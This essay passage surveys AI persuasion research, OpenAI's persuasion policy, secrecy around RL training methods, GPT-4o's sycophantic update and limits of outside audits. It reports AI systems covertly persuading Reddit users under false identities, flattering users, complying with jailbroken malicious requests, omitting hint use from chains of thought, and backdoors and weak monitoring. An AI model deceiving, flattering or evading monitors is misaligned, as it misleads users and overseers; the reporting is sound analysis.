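While the British experiments were under way, researchers at the University of Zurich were testing chatbots on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a symbol called a delta to the commenter who persuaded them.

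The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament of 15 pairwise comparisons. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the team posted them from accounts it controlled.

Two teams working at the same time each generated many replies and used a model to choose the best, before either had published its results. This is good evidence that an abuser could have thought of the method without reading about it.

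The Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% |
| The post and guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | 3% |

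As in the British study, personal information made little difference and imitation did not help. The comparison with humans is less reliable because more than half of the posts dropped out, and the remaining ones may not have been typical. Users can also give a delta as a courtesy to someone who argued well, and the team didn't measure whether the changes of mind lasted. Still, according to the abstract, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

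The accounts often used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after collecting their data. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the system's instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

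Before going public in April 2025, the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university, which had approved the study in advance, gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. After the public outcry, the team decided not to publish. Someone also closed public access to the extended abstract, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and put it online.

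The moderators wanted the study withheld as an ethical sanction, not to keep a dangerous method secret. Such a sanction is meant to stop researchers from benefiting from an experiment they should not have run, and to discourage others from running similar ones. It partly succeeded, because the team gave up a journal article, whereas Facebook's emotion experiment had already been published when the public objected in 2014. Nobody can yet tell whether the sanction deterred other researchers.

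Withholding the full paper achieved almost nothing as a safety measure. The extended abstract names the models and describes the steps, so a propagandist can still copy the approach. The public lost a paper that reviewers and other scientists could have checked, with an account of the discarded posts. The claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people still circulates without the details needed to test it.

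Researchers can study persuasion on Reddit with participants' consent. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* presents software that finds potential participants, messages them and asks them to agree to take part before a chatbot talks to them. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. In 2023, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI graded each risk from "low" to "critical". For persuasion, "critical" meant a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

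Recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old policy, OpenAI would not release a model rated above "medium" (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), so a rating one level higher could have blocked a product.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was dated 19 days earlier, but nothing shows that the two events were connected. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

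OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as labels that show where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse as replacements for the tests.

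Persuasion fits some of the criteria badly. The harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars, and human propagandists already do much of what a chatbot could do. Opinions also tend to change slowly enough for someone to respond. But OpenAI could not easily argue that persuasion is impossible to measure, since Hackenburg and colleagues were measuring it in OpenAI's models that same spring.

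Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their policies just as their models approached it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the company's second list, which covers risks that need more research.

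An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the change. He said that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with persuasion because it is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He was right that it is difficult to evaluate, since a convincing test needs thousands of people rather than an automated set of questions.

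OpenAI can enforce its terms of service against a campaign that misuses its products, but not against someone running Llama on a laptop. The terms also don't help OpenAI detect when its own update has made a model more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized the new policy for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the policy, a model fine-tuned from one below the "high" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Without a persuasion test, OpenAI would be unlikely to notice if a later update brought another jump in persuasiveness like the one in the March GPT-4o.

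OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasion but no longer promised to measure it before each major release. This goes further than the wider decline in disclosure by AI companies, because a whistleblower can leak a secret test result, or a regulator can demand it, only if the company ran the test.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework's list of risks in September 2025, drawing on its own research into how AI manipulates people. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also listed harmful manipulation, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. These are the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European rules probably did more than any experiment to bring the subject back into company policy.

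### Persuasion outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may not choose to sit through long, demanding political conversations in ordinary life. Participants in the British study stayed for seven turns on average, though they could leave after two and keep their fee, but they had signed up for a survey and had little else to do in it. If one person in a hundred had such conversations in ordinary life, a 9-point shift among them would move the population's average opinion by only 0.09 points.

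Shorter messages avoid some of this problem. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9 more. The effect also fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

Finding willing listeners is harder for an unknown propagandist than for a large AI company, because people already choose to have long conversations with commercial chatbots. If one of these chatbots began to favour a political position, by design or by accident, it would already have an audience. Measuring the companies' own models is therefore more important than the small number of known abuses might suggest.

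In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. That judgement is now a year old, and a successful campaign would try not to leave evidence. Newer models have outperformed real campaign advertisements in experiments. This makes them more attractive to campaigns, but the experiments do not show how many campaigns use them.

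There are a few documented cases of related abuse. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a Russian-affiliated propaganda site that began using OpenAI's technology to write articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. The propagandists benefited mainly from cheaper writing, which they had well before the persuasion experiments of 2024 and 2025.

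Scams are a better match for chatbots' strengths, since a fraudster may spend weeks gaining one victim's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which criminals build a false relationship before asking for money. They found that scam organizations already used language models widely. In a week-long test with volunteers, 46% complied with a harmless request from an AI agent, compared with 18% for human operators.

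General-purpose chatbots were good enough for these criminals, who already knew a great deal about manipulating people, so they did not have to wait for a published reward model. Withholding academic work on persuasion could at most have slowed later improvements to their methods.

Published research has so far produced more warnings than working defences. Gressel's team tested popular safety filters on romance-scam conversations, and the filters caught none, probably because each message looks like ordinary affection. Publishing this result might encourage a few more scammers to try chatbots, but it also gives the companies that sell the filters more reason to look at whole conversations.

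Reddit responded more directly in May 2025, shortly after the Zurich experiment became public, when its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human. The moderators' disclosure and the team's abstract had been enough to show that the forum could not recognize the bots itself. Such checks would also make it harder for a real propagandist to run dozens of accounts, though a person who passes the check can still paste in a chatbot's argument.

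## Does keeping reinforcement learning methods secret slow anyone down, and what does it hide?

GPT-2 was an early test of how long a company could keep a language model to itself. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it on 14 February as a model that had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI described the method in a paper and released a version about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. According to MIT Technology Review, the company moved in May to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full one.

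In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that delaying a release works only if a model is hard to copy, and that a great many people could have copied this one. They also thought large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

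An undergraduate in Munich had also trained a copy, using free computing from Google. He promised to release it but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, as he explains in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Some of them had also chosen a staged release, but it took only one group publishing to end the secret.

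OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. Survey respondents had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for a half-size version that was already public. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without a release.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked, because abusers could have used the smaller versions from February onwards, and OpenAI found no malicious use of those either. GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably.

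OpenAI's own detector for GPT-2 text relied partly on data that outsiders had rebuilt because OpenAI wouldn't share the original. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that Facebook's language model RoBERTa was one of the models trained on the students' dataset. OpenAI then built its detector on RoBERTa, and it caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output.

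### A product without a recipe

OpenAI explained its method when it held back GPT-2, but it sold o1 without disclosing the method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 as a model that works through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Customers could use an early version of o1 the same day.

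OpenAI wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) had taught o1 to reason, and that accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary.

Rivals still learned from the announcement that RL worked and that spending more on it would help, which was valuable to any laboratory considering whether to spend millions of dollars on it. Bostrom counted an idea alone as an information hazard for this reason, and a company can hardly advertise a product like o1 without revealing the idea.

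### How GRPO works

One rival, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had already published a suitable algorithm. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model alongside the first to predict how much reward an answer will earn, so the trainer can tell whether a result is better or worse than expected. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power.

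GRPO replaces the second model with an average. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the words in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes five answers to each of two questions and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

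| | Hard question, 1 of 5 right | Easy question, 4 of 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +2 | +0.5 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.5 | −2 |

The one correct answer to the hard question counts four times as much as each correct answer to the easy one, and training heavily penalizes the one wrong answer to the easy question. If all five answers to a question are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The trainer therefore has to find questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

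Two further terms keep the training stable. The first limits how much credit the model can get for changing a word's probability in one step. With a limit of 20%, for example, the credit grows as the probability rises from 10% to 12%, and raising it further adds nothing. The second penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which stops it from losing everything else it has learned as training raises its reward.

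In the February paper, DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a reward model. Accuracy on a standard set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful but much smaller than the one OpenAI reported for o1. DeepSeek still had to find out how much the same procedure would help with a much stronger starting model, long answers and simple rules that check whether a result is correct.

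GRPO was convenient rather than essential. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares it with PPO, another algorithm, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at the default setting in most public software, but nearly caught up once the researchers tuned that setting. A laboratory that didn't know about GRPO could have got similar results with more computing power and patience.

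### How long did o1's secret last?

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a description of its training. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with the date when a proprietary model on public sale first reached its score. R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since OpenAI had announced o1.

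Secrecy probably accounts for only part of those 130 days. DeepSeek needed a capable model to build R1 from, and it released that model, V3, in December 2024, only a few weeks before R1. If OpenAI had published its whole recipe in September, DeepSeek would still have had to finish V3 or something like it. DeepSeek also put a preview of a reasoning model online in November, about ten weeks after o1 appeared. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed DeepSeek by a couple of months, possibly less.

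OpenAI's secrecy delayed many university groups and smaller companies more. They could follow a published method but could not have worked one out themselves, which puts them in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. They had to wait for DeepSeek to publish, a decision OpenAI did not control, and they might have waited much longer if DeepSeek had kept its method secret too.

### Did DeepSeek discover the method or copy it?

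Within days of R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, a technique called distillation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence.

Distillation was certainly possible. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) did it openly in *O1 Replication Journey*, within eleven weeks of o1's release. They prompted o1 to produce long solutions, collected tens of thousands of them, and trained a downloadable model to imitate them. It solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series. The one-problem lead over o1-preview is too small to mean anything, but the team had roughly matched that model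 without knowing anything about its RL. Huang and colleagues complained that other groups were quietly doing the same and presenting the results as their own technical progress.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek answered the accusation when it submitted R1 to *Nature*, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, DeepSeek adds that the OpenAI-written answers in V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and that nobody had added them on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe worked well enough without copying.

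Independent discovery seems the better explanation for the method, because several groups were close to the same result. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, described RL with automatically checked answers in its November 2024 paper on the model Tülu 3. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its own RL-trained reasoning model in the same week as R1. The replications are weaker evidence than Tunstall suggests, because most of them started from models that might also have been trained on OpenAI's answers from the web. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can settle the question.

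Whether DeepSeek discovered the method or copied it hardly matters for judging OpenAI's policy. If DeepSeek discovered it, withholding the method gave OpenAI at most a few more months' lead. If DeepSeek copied it, the information came from a product OpenAI was selling to the public, and leaving the method unpublished could not have prevented that. Hiding the raw chain of thought was more effective protection, because that is what a copier would most want to imitate.

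### What publication made possible

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect within days, training a small model to play a number game for less than $30. Larger projects followed, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications from the first few months. The teams behind them had to fill large gaps because DeepSeek had withheld many of its settings and its training data, including the 800,000 examples it used to teach smaller models to reason.

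They filled the gaps quickly, mostly with R1's outputs. The company Hugging Face collected R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems. Light-R1 trained a model on about 76,000 solutions and then on 3,000 harder ones, and it scored 73.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen examples. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the RL research on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

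Publication also let people find out which claims were wrong. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, downloaded models whose makers had reported gains from RL and tested them under the same conditions. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Models also generate text partly at random, and changing only the random seed, the number that starts this process, shifted scores by 5 to 15 points. Running one model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

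The table gives average scores over ten runs for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model and two models that other groups made by training it further with RL. The figure after each score is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| With OpenRS's training | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| With DeepScaleR's training | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

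OpenRS had reported gains of 10–15%. In the new tests, its best-known gain, on the 2024 exam, was only one point, which could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR's gain was real and carried over to the 2025 exam. Several other methods improved scores on the 2024 exam but not on the 2025 one, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older test.

These corrections took about three months from R1's release and were possible because the makers had put their models online. If a company reports that a secret training method raised its model's score by ten points, outsiders can retest the finished model but usually can't get the version from before the training, so they can't tell whether the method did anything.

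Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that training small models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning gave larger and more reliable gains than RL did. So someone with a small budget gained less from DeepSeek's description of RL than from R1's weights, which they could use to generate as many worked solutions as they wanted. This fits the prediction that an RL method matters mainly to well-funded laboratories until someone releases a trained model.

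Most of the danger also came from the weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Keeping GRPO secret would not have made R1 any safer once the weights were online.

R1 shows its raw reasoning, which auditors have used to test it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it in their chain of thought. R1 did so 39% of the time, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour needs to know how often that reasoning leaves things out. Outsiders couldn't have run the same test on o1, because they could see only a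 summary of its reasoning.

### How far behind are the open models now?

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

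Other comparisons give longer delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap in hacking ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK institute AISI put that gap at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

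A model can also be less useful than its benchmark scores suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people did use the open models of summer 2026 for it. If they are right, the practical delay after o1 was much longer than 130 days.

None of these figures measures the effect of secrecy alone. A laboratory can fall behind because it doesn't know a method, lacks the chips or money to use it, or chose to spend its money on something else. Epoch AI's estimates of training computation help separate these causes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 after perhaps 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 and may have used 86 times as many as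 Kimi K2.5. Epoch marks both of the larger estimates as speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot got close to GPT-5 within six months with far less computation.

Moonshot couldn't have done this if an essential part of the recipe had stayed secret. It must have worked out good methods itself, learned them from published research, or trained on the outputs of better models. Moonshot also had much less computing power, so the delay from secrecy alone is probably shorter than the lag of three or four months, though nobody has measured it.

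Amazon is a useful comparison because it has plenty of chips and money and faces no export controls, yet it still trailed by six months. This could mean that know-how matters more than the Chinese results suggest, or only that Amazon started late or cared less about this model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the real lead is longer than outsiders can see, and a method kept completely secret would not show up in this kind of evidence until the company released a model that used it.

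An open-weight model doesn't necessarily have an open training method. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can run these models, but an auditor who finds a fault in one often can't trace it to the data that caused it.

### Companies publish less than they did

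DeepSeek's openness went against the general trend. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published the transformer, the design that nearly all these models use, also reportedly placed a six-month embargo on some papers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers revised their questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Publishing a method and weights,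 as DeepSeek had done, covers only part of what the index measures, which also includes where the data came from and how people use the model.

AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, rarely publish research, according to a July 2026 preprint. Most of them never published much. As more of the field's money and staff move to such companies, less of its work appears in public, even if no company changes its policy.

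### Safety or competition?

A company's stated reason for secrecy is weak evidence of its motive, so it helps to look at its other actions. A company worried about misuse should hold back the dangerous product as well as the paper, share the details with independent experts, and publish its findings about risks. If it were worried about rivals instead, it would have no reason to delay the product, but good reason to hide how the product works and anything embarrassing.

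GPT-2 fits the first description fairly well. OpenAI withheld the full model from the public, gave it to outside researchers and published their findings, including that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI may also have welcomed the publicity.

The secrecy about o1 seems to have much more to do with competition. OpenAI put the model on sale immediately, published its scores, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the main reason for the secrecy about GPT-4. He said safety was not yet as important a reason, but he expected that to change.

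OpenAI gave one serious safety argument for hiding o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. If users could read the chain of thought, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep it inoffensive, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor most needs to see. This is a good reason not to train the chain of thought to please people, but it justifies hiding the reasoning from customers only if the company couldn't otherwise resist that training. It doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from auditors, who could read the raw text under a confidentiality agreement.

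A company might also hide its methods from rivals for the sake of safety. If laboratories are racing to build systems that none of them can fully control, publishing a better training method speeds everyone up, while a leader with a few months' advantage has time to test more carefully. This argument is stronger than the one about misuse, and it doesn't assume that scammers learn from papers on methods like GRPO. But it depends on the leader using the time for testing. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, before R1 appeared. If a company uses its lead to build the next model sooner, secrecy helps it stay ahead of its rivals but doesn't slow the race.

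### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. They posted examples of it admiring bad business plans and encouraging someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the cause on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. RL training combines several reward signals, and OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

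OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured flattery. OpenAI launched it because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Secrecy did not prolong this fault by much, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and they could notice the problem and complain about it without access to the training method. But they couldn't find out the cause for themselves. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that people, and the reward models that learn from their choices, sometimes prefer a convincing flattering answer to a correct one. An outside expert who knew in advance that OpenAI was going to reward thumbs-ups could have predicted the trouble and suggested a test for it. OpenAI could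 have disclosed that plan in a sentence, without giving rivals an idea that was hard to come up with.

A fault that users enjoy, or can't see, would last longer. GPT-4o's unannounced gain in persuasiveness that spring did not prompt widespread complaints, and outsiders measured it only because they happened to be running a large experiment. OpenAI's account of the flattery was candid, and other companies could learn from it, but OpenAI wrote it after a public embarrassment. Nobody outside the company knows how many less noticeable faults its staff found, or how many of those they fixed.

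### What an audit from outside can't establish

Users and most researchers have only black-box access to a model. That was enough to notice the flattery, but Casper and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to rule out a fault.

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and an auditor testing a thousand a second would need more than 30 years to try them all. An auditor who has the weights can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search instead of guessing. No known technique finds every backdoor, but finding none this way is better evidence that the model has none than failing to guess the phrase.

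Black-box tests also don't reveal which part of a system produced a response. When a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter. An auditor who can test the model alone can tell which happened.

Asking a model why it did something doesn't solve the problem either, since its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. The useful evidence about GPT-4o's flattery was a record of which rewards OpenAI had changed and when. Casper and colleagues call access to such records "outside-the-box". Even the model's full weights wouldn't have directly revealed that the thumbs-up button was the cause.

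An October 2026 review by the evaluation group METR gives some idea of how much internal evidence matters. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the chance of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

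METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Testing Claude from outside would not have corrected this, because the monitoring is part of how Anthropic runs its models internally.

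There can be good reasons not to publish such examples, since a detailed list of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, perhaps including a future model trained on the published text. Showing them to METR was a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic lost some credibility by doing so, which makes it more believable that the company wasn't just hiding bad news. But sharing them was still Anthropic's choice. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but these describe what a company plans to do, while METR's doubts came from examples of how the monitoring had worked in practice.

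## What happened to outside research when platforms closed their data?

Researchers who study social media have depended on companies' choices in the same way for years. Until 2018 the largest platforms let almost anyone collect data in bulk. They have since closed most of those channels. Each closure has a date, so researchers can compare the work done before and after it.

### Cambridge Analytica and the case for closing

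Twitter opened a free API in September 2006, when the site was six months old, according to Nieman Lab. Platforms built APIs mainly so that other companies would make apps for them. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, describe public-interest research as an incidental benefit. Before Twitter began charging for access, anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), and research institutions could search the whole archive.

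Facebook's API carried a greater risk, because users could let an app read their friends' information without the friends' consent. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this feature in a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", which about 270,000 people installed. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

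The press exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018. Facebook soon raised its estimate of affected users from about 50 million to as many as 87 million, according to Segarra (2018), *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*. The higher figure is more than 300 people for each person who installed the quiz. Facebook admitted that it did not know precisely what data the app had shared, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*.

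The platforms had a serious privacy argument. Kogan had a university post, the people who took the quiz had clicked to agree, and Facebook's terms forbade passing the data on. None of this protected the quiz takers' friends, and Facebook had no reliable way to get the data back. Another academic project also went wrong. Other Cambridge researchers collected data on millions of people through a quiz called myPersonality, and in 2018 *New Scientist* reported that a working password for the dataset had been online for four years.

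Public posts can also be dangerous when collected in bulk. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that the company Geofeedia had used data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to help police monitor protesters.

In April 2018 Facebook began to require its approval for any app that asked for users' check-ins, likes, photos, posts, videos, events or groups, according to MLex's *Facebook increases estimate for impact of Cambridge Analytica breach, announces privacy changes* (2018). Mimizuka and colleagues write that Facebook's restrictions effectively ended all systematic collection of its data within its terms of service. But the change that would have stopped Kogan's app came in 2015, when Facebook stopped apps from reading friends' data. Much of what researchers lost in 2018 was access to public pages and groups.

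Facebook offered a replacement through Social Science One, a partnership that gave approved academics a dataset about links people had shared. The project ended after one round of research because of delays and unreliable data. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published and noticed that their numbers did not match. The dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not determine. Researchers had been using the data for more than a year, and they could not have found the error from the dataset alone.

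### The Ad Observatory

Researchers can avoid a platform's API by asking users to share what they see. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, recruited thousands of volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out most targeting information. The project also found political ads that Facebook had failed to label as political.

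Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from the archive's API and from CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public posts. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order that the US Federal Trade Commission had imposed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

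The comparison with Cambridge Analytica is weak. According to the researchers, the people who had not agreed were advertisers, whose names were already on the advertisements. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Two days after Facebook acted, a Federal Trade Commission official wrote to the company that the order did not bar it from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook could reasonably worry about browser extensions in general, since developers can change the code after people install them, but it could have reviewed this one as Mozilla did.

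### Twitter's prices and the end of CrowdTangle

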